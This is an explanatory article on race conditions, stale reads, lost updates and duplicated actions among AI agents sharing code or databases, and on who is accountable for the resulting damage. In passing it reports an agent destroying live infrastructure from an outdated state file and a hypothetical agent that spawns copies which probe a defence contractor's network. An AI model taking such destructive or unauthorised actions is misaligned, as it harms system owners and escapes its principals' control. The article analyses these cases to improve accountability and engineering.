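# Accountability and race conditions among AI agents that share a repository or database

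## Agents, shared state and the question of who answers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading and changing things outside itself, such as files, databases and other programs. Many programmers now run several agents at once on the same project. These agents can overwrite or duplicate one another's changes even when each does its own task correctly. Afterwards, it can be hard to tell which agent did what, on whose behalf, and who has to put the damage right. Computer scientists have studied clashes between concurrent programs since the 1970s. Deciding who is responsible for a clash is a matter for auditing and law, which developed to deal with the conduct of people.

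### A task that disappears

Suppose a small company keeps its to-do list in a single text file. Version 1 holds two items, "fix the login page" and "update the prices". Ana, who looks after the company's website, asks an agent to add "renew the security certificate". At about the same time, her colleague Ben asks an agent to add "back up the customer records".

| Step | Action | Items in the file afterwards |
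|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's agent reads the file | login page, prices |
| 2 | Ben's agent reads the file | login page, prices |
| 3 | Ana's agent adds its item and writes the whole file back | login page, prices, certificate |
| 4 | Ben's agent adds its item and writes the whole file back | login page, prices, backup |

Both agents report success. The certificate is no longer on the list, so nobody renews it, and three weeks later customers' browsers warn them against visiting the company's site.

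Ana and Ben used the same product, built on the same model. They had two *instances* (running copies) of it, each with its own task. An instance acts through *tool calls*, in which it produces a structured request and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result as text. A *read* is a tool call that fetches data, and a *write* is one that changes it. The to-do file is *shared state*, meaning data or a live system that more than one instance can read and change.

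The problem arises from the *context*, the text available to an instance, which consists of its instructions, what it has read and what it has done so far. After step 2, the context of Ben's instance held a copy of version 1. Step 3 changed the file but not that copy, so in step 4 the instance wrote a list that would have been right if version 1 had still been current. The "success" message meant only that the software had saved the file.

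Database researchers call this fault a lost update. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes one that occurred when two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on the same app from separate folders. Each created a database migration (a numbered script that changes a database's structure) and numbered it 267. The scripts had different contents but the same filename, and one silently replaced the other. Meiklejohn, who had spent a decade working on distributed databases, also saw an instance "fix" a bug by undoing a change that another had made on purpose. This is one programmer's account of one project, so it shows that such problems can happen with two instances and an ordinary codebase, but not how often they do.

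Running agents in parallel was an established but minority practice in 2026. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found from usage data up to June that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex agent ran three or more at once at some point each week. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 69% of respondents worked with a single agent and 16% with several overlapping or coordinated ones. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) reported a median of five agents per person, but the company, which sells software for running such systems, surveyed only people who already used agents. On a much larger scale, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reported on 1,000 agents sharing one code repository and one database.

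Agents' changes can also overlap when the agents don't run at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) counted pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting to be accepted into a repository (the store of a project's files and their history). In 40.2% of 2,807 repositories, at least two pull requests from agents were open at once. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the sample, 79.4% overlapped with another, which suggests that a minority of busy repositories accounts for most of the parallel work. These figures overstate how many agents were running simultaneously, because a pull request can stay open for days after the instance behind it has finished. They better indicate how often one agent's change might conflict with another's.

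### The parties and what each controls

Several parties might have to answer for the lost certificate, and each had its own means of preventing the loss.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an instance acts. Here that is Ben, and through him the company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, likens the relationship to ordinary agency, in which one person authorises another to act. The user delegates authority and sets the goals, tasks and limits in the prompt. Ben could have told the instance to read the file again just before saving, but he had no reason to think of it because he had no sign that Ana's instance was at work.

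Principals may also have less control as the number of agent instances grows. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) gave 16 participants a planning tool, a log of runs and a dashboard for supervising parallel coding sessions. Participants completed 63% more tickets in short tasks and supervised, on average, one more agent at the peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more able to redirect the agents. The study was small and measured perceived rather than actual control, but the tools seem to have increased output more readily than control.

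The *operator* is the organisation that sets up and runs the agents; EU law calls it the deployer. It decides how many instances run, which files they can reach and which credentials they use, and it can stop them. A language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to act as anyone's agent, so the law of agency does not strictly apply to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless predicts that courts will treat the system as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound by what it does, because the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as acting on its behalf. In the example, the operator is the company, which could have made the two instances take turns.

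The *developer* makes the model or the agent product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the developer as "a third person in the room", absent from the traditional pairing of principal and agent, who sets the agent's scope and capabilities. For Ana and Ben, the developer's most important decision was how the editing tool saved changes. The tool replaced the whole file when it could have inserted one line, and it did not compare the file on disk with the version the instance had read.

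The last party is the owner of the platform the agents act on, such as a code-hosting service or a database provider. The owner controls who may write, whether the platform accepts a write based on an old version, and how long earlier versions are kept. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that letting agents interact without restriction or moderation is a decision about safety architecture, and that a platform operator who does so owes the same duty of care as a developer who leaves out content filters. The argument concerns social platforms built for agents to meet. It applies only partly to a code host, because the host does not set out to bring agents together and its customers choose many of the rules for their own repositories.

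One person or organisation often fills several of these roles. A programmer working alone is both principal and operator, and when OpenAI's staff use Codex on company business, OpenAI is principal, operator and developer. The harder cases involve instances that serve different principals, or that run under different operators and interact only through the shared state.

### Four questions about one loss

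The missing certificate raises four questions: what went wrong, which instance acted, what caused the loss, and who is accountable for it. Each question requires different evidence, but people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

An instance overwrote text it had never read, and an item disappeared from the file. Anyone with all three versions can discover this in a minute by comparing them, but someone with only version 3 sees an ordinary list and will probably start from the expired certificate and ask Ana why she forgot it.

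*Attribution* means establishing which instance acted, which in this example means tying the write in step 4 to Ben's instance and so to Ben. If both instances used one company login, the file's history shows the same name for both writes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat "Which AI Did It?" as the first question to answer about liability. They use "thin identity" to mean a link between every action of an AI and some human principal. They point out that such links require a way of telling AIs apart, because otherwise an investigator may attribute one AI's action to another AI's principal. In the example, Ana could be blamed for the write that erased her own item.

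Correctly attributing the destructive write does not settle what caused the loss. Ben's instance made that write only because it came last; had the writes landed in the opposite order, Ana's instance would have erased Ben's item. The loss also depended on three conditions that neither instance chose: an editing tool that replaced whole files, a file store that accepted a write based on version 1 when version 2 already existed, and a company that let both instances edit the file at once. If any of these had been different, the certificate would have stayed on the list.

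Who is accountable depends on who had a duty, not only on what happened to the file. A customer who lost sales while the site was down would have little reason to care which instance wrote last, because one company ran both. If Ana and Ben had worked for rival contractors, each with its own agents, the order of the writes might decide who pays.

Opinion is divided on who should be responsible. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which draws on interviews with AI governance practitioners, reports that regulators want responsibility to lie with the deployer and not the model vendor. The practitioners said that deployers struggle to keep human oversight of every agent and decision. They feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them, especially where the agents can write to systems and the harm cannot be reversed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves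 open whether responsibility lies with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation. It adds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to assign clearly.

### Accountability and auditability

A company may accept responsibility for its agents without knowing what they did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of enabling an auditor to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability if it creates and keeps enough reliable records for an auditor to do this, and lets the auditor see them. Auditing means using those records to work out what happened. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can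 be accountable without auditability, which it breaks down into five conditions, including the integrity of the evidence.

A log's content matters more than its size. Nian and colleagues allow three outcomes when a record is checked against a policy: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that if the record lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the record whether the system followed the rule, however many events it contains.

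One possible rule for the to-do list is that no instance may replace a version it has not read. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know which version the instance had read before each write. A log that records only the time, login and full text of each write does not include this. The auditor might guess it from the missing item, but a guess is a weak basis for assigning blame.

Their definition of accountability is narrower than the everyday one, which requires an identified person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences. An audit in their scheme ends by naming a responsible component, or a chain that runs from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service. The component may be an editing tool, which cannot pay compensation. Even a flawless log does not create accountability in the everyday sense unless a contract, law or company rule assigns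 that duty to someone.

The log is not always necessary in this fuller sense either. A legal rule could make operators pay for whatever their agents break, and the customer who lost sales would then be compensated without anyone reconstructing steps 1 to 4. But without evidence, the company could not explain the loss, stop it from recurring, or show that the developer's tool was at fault and recover part of the cost. The claim that accountability needs auditability is therefore stronger when someone has to explain an event or divide the blame for it than when the only aim is to compensate the victim.

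### Why instances are not a team of employees

Offices have long had several people changing the same records, and they have methods for finding out who introduced errors. These methods rely on facts about employees that do not hold for instances of a model.

Employees normally have separate logins, but two instances often share one, because each inherits the access of the person who started it or because the operator has set up a single account for all its agents. The system's records then attribute the actions of several agents to one actor. Employees also learn a good deal by talking to each other, and Ana might have mentioned the certificate to Ben over lunch. Their instances had no such channel, and each had only its own context. Unless the software passed a message between them or one of them read the file again, neither would have any sign that the other existed.

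Instances can also multiply and disappear. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. By then the agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The story is fiction, but operators already routinely end instances as soon as their tasks are done, leaving only what the operator or the platform saved. A manager can ask an employee months later what she was thinking, but a fresh instance of the same model would have no memory of the to-do list and could only interpret whatever records survived.

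For accountability, the most important difference between an AI instance and an employee is that the instance has nothing to lose. An employee risks her job and reputation, and the law can hold her personally liable for her own wrongs, as Arbel and colleagues stress. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the law enforces these duties with remedies against the agent. Because an AI agent "can owe nothing", the duties have to move to someone else, such as the deployer.

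Arbel and colleagues think that human liability will not be enough, because people cannot foresee or watch everything that capable agents do in pursuit of their goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that would forfeit property if it did harm. This might help with agents that pursue harmful ends, but it does little for Ana and Ben. Their instances were only trying to add an item to a list, and the threat of a penalty would not have put version 2 into the context of Ben's instance. A file store that refused the outdated write would have saved the certificate, as would a tool that inserted a single line, and it was up to people to choose either one.

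## Race conditions and stale state

Database researchers described the fault behind the lost certificate, and several related ones, decades before anyone ran language models in parallel. Some occur when two agents write to the same place, and an investigator can find these by comparing versions of one file. Others occur between agents that never write to the same file and are much harder to trace.

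### The common faults

A *race condition* is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent actions happen. Suppose one agent empties a project's build folder to free disk space while another packages the same folder for release. Neither agent's instructions specify the order, so customers get the new version if the packaging happens first and an empty archive if the clean-up does.

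A *lost update* is a change silently wiped out because another writer started from the same old version. Ben's instance produced one when it saved a to-do list without Ana's item. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one agent speeding up a function in a shared file while another fixes a bug in a different function of that file. Whichever saves last erases the other's work. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for coordinating agents, formally defines a lost update as a case where two agents read an item at version v, each prepares a change, and both commit expecting version v, with no re-reading after the first commit. This definition doesn't cover whether the final text still makes sense.

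A user of the LangChain developers' forum described a test in the thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* Five Claude Code agents worked on one repository at once, and about 24% of their intended changes disappeared, including all of one agent's login routes. The poster was promoting a tool that prevents such losses, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common they are. The build still passed, which is more telling. Faulty code can make a build fail, but a build will often succeed when a whole feature is missing.

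A *stale read* occurs when an instance relies on a value that has changed since the instance read it. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads a file containing a function called f_A and starts writing a new file that calls that function. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function to func_A. When A finishes, its code calls a function that no longer exists under that name.

In a *check-then-act* fault, an agent checks a condition and then acts as if it still held. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that must pass validation before anyone promotes it to the official version. One agent reads that the snapshot has passed. A second agent reruns the validation, which now fails, and records the failure. The first agent then promotes the snapshot despite the recorded failure. The two migrations numbered 267 in Meiklejohn's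 project probably arose similarly, with each instance looking up the last number in use and taking the next.

*Write skew* occurs when two agents read overlapping data and each changes a different item, and the two changes together break a rule that either alone would have respected. Suppose a company must always keep at least one backup and currently has two, from Monday and Tuesday. Agents A and B both see the two backups. A then deletes Monday's to save space, and B deletes Tuesday's. No backup is left, even though neither agent overwrote the other's changes.

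A lost update is a stale read followed by a write to the same item, while write skew is a pair of stale reads followed by writes to different items. An investigator can find the lost update in the history of the to-do file, where an item vanishes between two versions. The write skew is harder to spot because the history of each backup shows only one ordinary deletion by an agent with permission to make it.

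### Serializability and the precedence graph

Database theory has a standard that covers these cases without listing every possible fault. A concurrent run is *serializable* if its outcome matches that of running the agents one after another in some order. If Ana's agent had finished before Ben's started, or the other way round, the to-do list would have ended with four items. It ended with three, so the run was not serializable.

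Eswaran, Gray, Lorie and Traiger used this idea in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* (1976) to define correct behaviour for concurrent transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that belong together. Testing for it directly is hard. Papadimitriou proved in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates* (1979) that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. Database designers therefore use a stricter test that is easy to carry out, which Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman set out in their textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (1987). Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, apply the same test to agents. It uses three kinds of dependency between two agents, A and B:

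| Dependency | A acts first | B acts later |
|---|---|---|
| Write–read | A writes an item | B reads what A wrote |
| Write–write | A writes an item | B writes the same item |
| Read–write (antidependency) | A reads an item | B writes that item |

The *precedence graph* has a point for each agent and, for every dependency, an arrow from the agent that acted first to the one that acted later. An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in any serial order that reproduces what happened. Such an order exists if the arrows form no cycle, because one can then list the agents so that every arrow points forward. A cycle makes this impossible, since each agent in it would have to come both before and after the others.

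In the to-do list example, Ben's agent read the file before Ana's agent wrote it, which gives an arrow from Ben's agent to Ana's. Ana's agent also read the file before Ben's agent wrote it, which gives an arrow back. The two arrows form a cycle, a sign that something may be wrong. A run without a cycle is always serializable, but the test is stricter than serializability, so a run with a cycle can still end in an acceptable state.

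A stale read does not by itself make a run non-serializable, as the example of the renamed function shows. Agent A read the old file before agent B changed it, so there is an arrow from A to B. If B never looked at A's new file, there is no arrow back and the run is serializable. Running A first and B second would have produced the same broken call, because B would have renamed the function without checking who used it. Yang and colleagues present the example as a breach of isolation, the property that each agent's work proceeds as if no other agent were running, but under their own definition it becomes one only with a further step. If B had searched the repository for uses of f_A and found none because A had not yet saved its file, B's search would come before A's write and the arrows would form a cycle. In that case, running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided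 the fault.

Serializability also does not prevent every race condition. In the build-folder example, if one agent empties the folder and another then packages it, the archive is empty even if the second agent starts an hour after the first has finished. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every serial order leaves each agent a state from which it can succeed. They classify violations of this assumption as specification failures rather than concurrency failures. In practice, this places the fault with whoever set two incompatible tasks without fixing their order.

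Drawing the graph also requires a record of what each agent read, but many systems record mainly what agents wrote. Lyu and colleagues report that *S-Bus*, which reconstructs agents' reads from their web traffic, missed 74% of the reads in one coding workload. A graph drawn from such an incomplete record might show no cycle only because it lacks the arrows that the missing reads would have added.

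### The trial-deployment example

Lyu and colleagues measured a clash of this kind on a live cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Each program runs as a *deployment*, whose settings include an *image*, the packaged version of the program that the machines load.

A faulty update had put three services, geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Separately, Agent B had to prepare a canary deployment of geo, which is a trial deployment that would take a small share of customers' traffic at the next release. B was to copy the image geo was currently using and leave the canary with no running copies for the time being.

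| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | geo and two other services are on the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | A lists the deployments | A finds three to repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image in its context |
| 6.1 s | B creates the trial deployment | The trial is on the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | geo, profile and reservation are on the good image; the trial is still on the bad one |

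Both agents reported success. The trial deployment had no running copies, so it triggered no alarm, and the mistake would have become apparent only when the next release sent customers to that deployment.

No serial order leads to this state. If A had gone first, it would have repaired geo, and B would then have copied the good image. If B had gone first, it would have created the trial on the bad image, but A would then have found four faulty deployments and repaired them all, including the trial.

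The agents conflicted because each read something that the other then changed. B read geo's image before A changed it, which puts an arrow from B to A in the precedence graph. A listed the deployments before B added one, which puts an arrow from A to B. The second dependency is easy to miss because A never read B's deployment, but listing the deployments meant reading the whole set, which B then changed. A rule against two agents editing the same object would have made no difference, because A changed geo, profile and reservation while B created something new. Database researchers call late additions like B's phantoms. In 1976, Eswaran and colleagues proposed handling them with predicate locks, which cover everything that matches a description.

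Neither agent reasoned badly. Each agent's readings were accurate when it made them, and its writes followed from its task. Before finishing, A listed the deployments again, saw the trial and judged it to be outside the incident A was repairing. This was defensible, since the trial had not existed when the faulty update took effect. A single trace cannot establish Lyu and colleagues' claim that no stronger model would have acted differently. A had a chance to notice the problem when it listed the deployments again, and a more suspicious model might have checked the trial's image.

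A log of writes would correctly show that B put the trial on the bad image, but B's task was to copy whatever geo was running. Someone who reviewed either agent's work in isolation would find nothing to criticise.

The example shows that such a clash is possible on real infrastructure. It is not evidence of how often clashes happen, because Lyu and colleagues took A's task from an existing benchmark and wrote B's task by hand to conflict with it.

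### Why slow inference widens the window

The clash could happen only if B read geo's image before A repaired it, and A listed the deployments before B created the trial. Such overlaps are more likely the longer an agent takes between reading something and acting on it. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, but Yang and colleagues point out that a language model can spend seconds or minutes on inference (producing its next text) between tool calls that take milliseconds. They call this mismatch "temporal asymmetry".

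A simple formula gives a sense of the effect. Suppose that others change an object at random moments, independently of one another and of the agent, at an average rate λ. If the agent takes time T between reading the object and acting on it, the expected number of changes in that interval is λT. Under these assumptions the number of changes follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no change at all is exp(−λT). The chance that the agent's reading is stale by the time it acts is therefore

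1 − exp(−λT).

The table assumes that each other writer changes the object once every ten minutes on average.

| Other writers | Time from reading to acting | Chance that the reading is stale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 milliseconds | 0.008% |
| 1 | 3 minutes | 26% |
| 9 | 90 seconds | 74% |
| 9 | 3 minutes | 93% |

An agent encounters stale state about a quarter of the time under conditions where an ordinary program rarely does. Faster models reduce the risk, but they help less when many agents are at work. With nine other writers, halving the thinking time from three minutes to 90 seconds lowers the risk only from 93% to 74%.

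The relevant time is often much longer than a single inference, because an agent keeps using the copy in its context until something refreshes it. If one writer makes a change every ten minutes on average, the chance that a reading is stale after an hour is 99.8%. Agents also tend to read widely, searching whole repositories or listing everything in a cluster. If an agent reads forty files that each change once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one of them changes within three minutes is 18%.

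Changes tend to come in bursts, less regularly than the formula assumes, for instance when a manager starts several agents on related tasks at once. For an agent that starts at a random time, bursts carry less risk than the same number of changes spread at random, because many of the changes fall into the same few intervals. But the formula understates the risk for an agent launched as part of a burst, because that agent works at the same time as the others. The formula is best read as an illustration of how the risk grows with time and the number of writers.

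It also gives the chance of a stale reading, not the chance of harm. In Zheng and colleagues' snapshot example, somebody might update an audit field without changing the validation result, which leaves the agent's copy out of date but the snapshot still safe to promote. The researchers scripted 1,600 harmless changes in a PostgreSQL database and found that a rule rejecting writes to any item whose version had changed blocked 80% of the actions, though all of them were safe. The 80% reflects how many of the scripted changes touched the item itself, so it doesn't estimate how often staleness is harmless in practice. But it does show that a count of stale reads can greatly overstate the damage.

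An agent cannot be expected to sense the difference. Zheng and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each proposed action, then checked whether that confidence predicted which actions were safe. The two largest models tested, with 31 and 27 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. These models are fairly small, and a larger one might express its doubts better in general, but it would have the same difficulty here because the change it needs to know about is not in its context.

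### Are coordination failures really races?

If agents' readings go stale so easily, races might explain many failures blamed on poor coordination or communication. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Yang and colleagues argue that many such failures are fundamentally problems of concurrency control, the branch of database research that deals with simultaneous access. Their claim covers systems in which agents read or change shared data during long periods of inference.

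To show how large the problem is, they reinterpret the results of two earlier studies. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 200 transcripts and sorted the failures into a taxonomy called MAST. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information to find the answer.

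| Failure category | Study | Share | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent misalignment | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads, inconsistent state |
| Premature submission | Silo-Bench | 37.2% | Missing synchronisation barriers |
| Consensus failure | Silo-Bench | 29.9% | Concurrent conflicting states |

The last column is Yang and colleagues' interpretation. Neither study defined these categories as races, and details in both give reasons to doubt the relabelling.

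MAST divides inter-agent misalignment into six kinds of failure: resetting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting inconsistently with one's own reasoning. A race could cause some of these. An agent might seem to ignore a correction that arrived too late. But the mismatch between reasoning and action, the most common of the six, can occur in an agent working alone. In the conference version of the study, this mismatch accounts for 13.2% of failures, and the six together account for about 32.3%. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 36.9% for the six from an earlier version. Races were also unlikely in some of the systems studied. In MetaGPT, for example, one role hands its output to the next, as on an assembly line.

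In *CoAgent*, Lyu and colleagues also say that MAST's misalignment category includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, but MAST doesn't describe any of the category's six kinds of failure that way.

The case for reinterpreting Silo-Bench is weaker still. Its agents already work in synchronised rounds, and what one agent sends or writes in a round becomes visible to the others at the start of the next. An agent that submits too early has usually collected too few values, rather than read an outdated one. In one run, an agent had to combine numbers held by 100 agents but submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of them. A rule that nobody may submit until all the data has arrived would have helped, and Liu and colleagues recommend more explicit synchronisation. But they think the main weakness is in the agents' reasoning, specifically in judging whether they have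 enough information and combining it correctly. Terry Jingchen Zhang and Wenyuan Jiang co-wrote both papers, but the papers explain the same failures differently.

Serializability is also the wrong standard for these tasks. It requires the outcome to match that of agents working one at a time, which presupposes that each agent could do its job alone. Silo-Bench is designed so that none can. Yang and colleagues note that systems with disjoint inputs face less concurrency risk and may be limited by reasoning or communication instead. Silo-Bench seems to fall largely under this exception, since it gives every agent a separate piece of the data.

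The benchmark does allow real lost updates in one of its three communication methods, where agents share files and the last write wins if two agents write to the same file at once. If lost updates caused many of the failures, we would expect this method to do worst. It did worst for only one of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, which succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files and about 39% and 40% with the two kinds of messaging. For the other two models, shared files came second. The comparison is rough because the methods differ in other ways, but it does not suggest that lost updates were the main cause of failure.

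Yang and colleagues also add the two Silo-Bench percentages and report that concurrency accounts for 67.1% of failures. This is wrong because the percentages are shares of all 301 runs that Liu and colleagues classified, including 153 successes, and because the sum counts the 67 runs with both faults twice. One or both faults occurred in 135 runs, which is 45% of all runs, or 91% of the 148 failures if none of the 135 succeeded. The corrected share of failures is higher than the published one, but it measures how often agents submitted early or disagreed, whether or not concurrency was the cause.

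Races may still be common. Yang and colleagues observe that current benchmarks report overall success rates and cannot distinguish failures of capability from failures of concurrency, so we cannot tell from existing figures how many failures are races. That is a good argument for building benchmarks that vary the amount of contention between agents. Experiments that change how agents share work are more informative, and Yang and colleagues cite several, including one on separate working copies, called CAID. In another, on a system called CodeR, the share of programming issues resolved fell from 22% to 10% when its developers removed the graph that determined which tasks had to wait for others. However, the graph may have helped by giving the agents a better plan as well as by preventing them from interfering with each other.

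The first of four opposing views the paper addresses is that sufficiently capable models will sort out conflicts themselves. Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. They add that negotiating in natural language wastes inference, and that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The staleness formula supports the claim that conflicts become almost certain, although a careful model can shorten its exposure by rereading a value just before using it. Auditing matters for accountability because, if agents avoid clashes only through habits learned in training, nobody has an explicit rule to check their actions against.

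Others hold that ordinary database locks and transactions are enough. The paper argues that these methods need adapting because agents are unpredictable and inference is far more expensive than the operations the methods were designed for. This argument is more about cost than correctness. A lock would still have prevented the clash over the trial deployment, but one agent would have had to wait.

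A third group favours eventual consistency, in which copies of the data may differ for a while but eventually agree. Yang and colleagues object that copies can agree and still be wrong. In the trial deployment, for example, every part of the cluster could agree that it was on the bad image.

The last objection is that software engineers already have the necessary tools in branches, automated tests and established protocols for distributed systems. The authors accept these as a starting point but say that an agent still lacks clear guarantees about what other agents can change while it thinks. This is their least developed reply, and how much it matters depends on how well the existing tools perform. They acknowledge that they discuss the trade-offs only qualitatively and leave wider testing to future work.

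### Stale state with and without a race

Outdated information can cause damage without any race at all, and the difference affects both the remedy and the search for whoever is responsible.

A race condition between ordinary automated processes, not language models, caused Amazon's DynamoDB database service to fail in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption in the Northern Virginia region lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:20 p.m. the next day and affected several AWS services at different times. InfoQ (2025) reports that AWS traced it to a hidden defect in the system that manages DynamoDB's entries in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses.

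That system used plans, each listing the addresses that DynamoDB's name should point to, and processes called enactors put the plans into effect. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, one enactor was unusually slow and was still working through an old plan when another had moved on to a newer one. The slow enactor had checked whether its plan was out of date, but that check was stale by the time it applied the plan. The other enactor then found an old plan in use and deleted it during its routine clean-up. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, so programs that looked up the service could no longer find it.

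Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave a slightly different account in a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He described three enactors rather than two, and said that unusual delays in obtaining a lock had led one of them to install the stale plan. Obtaining a lock does not update a check made earlier. Both accounts describe a check-then-act fault that depended on timing. If the enactors had run one after another, either the newer plan would have replaced the old one, or the slow enactor would have found the newer plan when it checked and stopped.

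Stale state can cause damage even when operations don't overlap. In early 2026, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev reported that an agent working from an outdated Terraform state file had destroyed live infrastructure. Terraform creates, changes and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases, and its state file records which resources it manages. If that record is wrong, a command to remove the listed resources can delete resources that people still depend on.

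The file was out of date before the agent opened it, so no second writer had to intervene between the agent's read and its action. Running the agent alone would not have helped, and neither would checking that the file had stayed the same since the agent read it. Comparing the file with the infrastructure actually running, before the agent deleted anything, would have been useful. Since there is no interleaving to reconstruct, investigators of such a case have to establish who maintained the file, who gave it to the agent, and who allowed the agent to destroy live systems based on it.

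## Duplicated actions

A *duplicated action* is one whose effect happens more times than intended, such as a refund that a customer receives twice. Whereas a lost update leaves someone's work missing, a duplicate leaves an extra record that looks as genuine as the original, so neither record shows any sign of a fault.

Duplicated actions arise in three ways. An agent may repeat a request because it never received a reply to the first one. Two instances may start the same task without knowing about each other. Instances of one model may also independently choose the same action, even when they were given different tasks or none at all. The remedy depends on the cause. A reference number can stop a refund from being issued twice, but it does not help when two agents write the same feature in different code.

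### Idempotence

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the status of invoice 31 to paid" is idempotent, because the status is already "paid" on the second attempt and nothing changes. "Create a payment of $40" is not, because every repeat creates another payment. Lyu and colleagues similarly distinguish blind writes, which set a value regardless of the previous one, from read-modify-writes, which build on the previous value, for instance by adding an entry to a list.

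Small differences in wording matter here. An agent can safely repeat "delete Monday's backup", but "delete the oldest backup" removes another one each time.

Repeating an idempotent action is safe only if nothing else changes the same data in between. Suppose an agent marks invoice 31 as "paid" and an accountant then changes the status to "disputed". A delayed repeat of the agent's request would set the status back to "paid" and erase the accountant's change, even though the action is idempotent.

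### Lost replies and delivery guarantees

Suppose a customer who paid $120 for three lamps returns one, and an agent asks a payment service to refund $40. After ten seconds without a reply, the software around the agent reports a timeout. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request never reached the service, the service made the refund but its reply was lost, or the request is still in a queue and the service will make the refund in a minute.

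If an agent never repeats a request for a $40 refund, the refund happens *at most once*, and the customer may get nothing. If it repeats the request until it receives a confirmation, the refund happens *at least once*, and the customer may get $80. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, both policies are relatively simple, but it is harder to guarantee that an action happens *exactly once*. Many message queues, which hand out work to programs, use at-least-once delivery. As *Handling duplicate messages using the Idempotent consumer pattern* (2020) explains, a program may update a database and then crash before it acknowledges the message. The queue then delivers the message again, and the update happens twice.

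The agent could look up the customer's refunds before trying again. That works if the service has already made the refund and the lookup is up to date, but not if the request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot solve the problem in general. If the original request never arrived, an agent that always completes the task must resend it by some time T. If the original is instead delayed and takes effect after T, every lookup until then gives the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it at the same moment and the customer gets two refunds. An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking, and few services publish such a limit.

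### Idempotency keys

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Stripe, PayPal and other payment companies already use such keys, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common format and rules for the web. Applied to the lamp, the method works as follows:

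1. The caller creates a key, K7, and saves it before sending anything.
2. The caller sends "refund $40 from this payment" with K7 attached.
3. The service searches its records for K7 and finds nothing. It records the key with a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum of its contents, then makes the refund and stores its reply.
4. The reply gets lost, and the caller times out.
5. The caller sends the same request again, with K7 attached.
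6. The service finds K7 and returns the stored reply without making another refund.

The customer receives $40. If the original request had never arrived, the service would have received K7 for the first time in step 5 and made the refund then. The caller can therefore retry without knowing what happened to its first attempt.

If the repeat arrives while the service is still processing the original, the service should return a conflict error, and the caller can try again later. If a request reuses K7 with different contents, such as a refund of $45, the service should reject it.

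The service must look up and record the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the service could find no record of K7 for either and issue two refunds, which is another check-then-act fault. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related weakness in a draft payment protocol that updated the running total of spending before it replied. If the reply was lost, a retry could count the same charge twice. The proposed fix saves the key, the cost and the result together.

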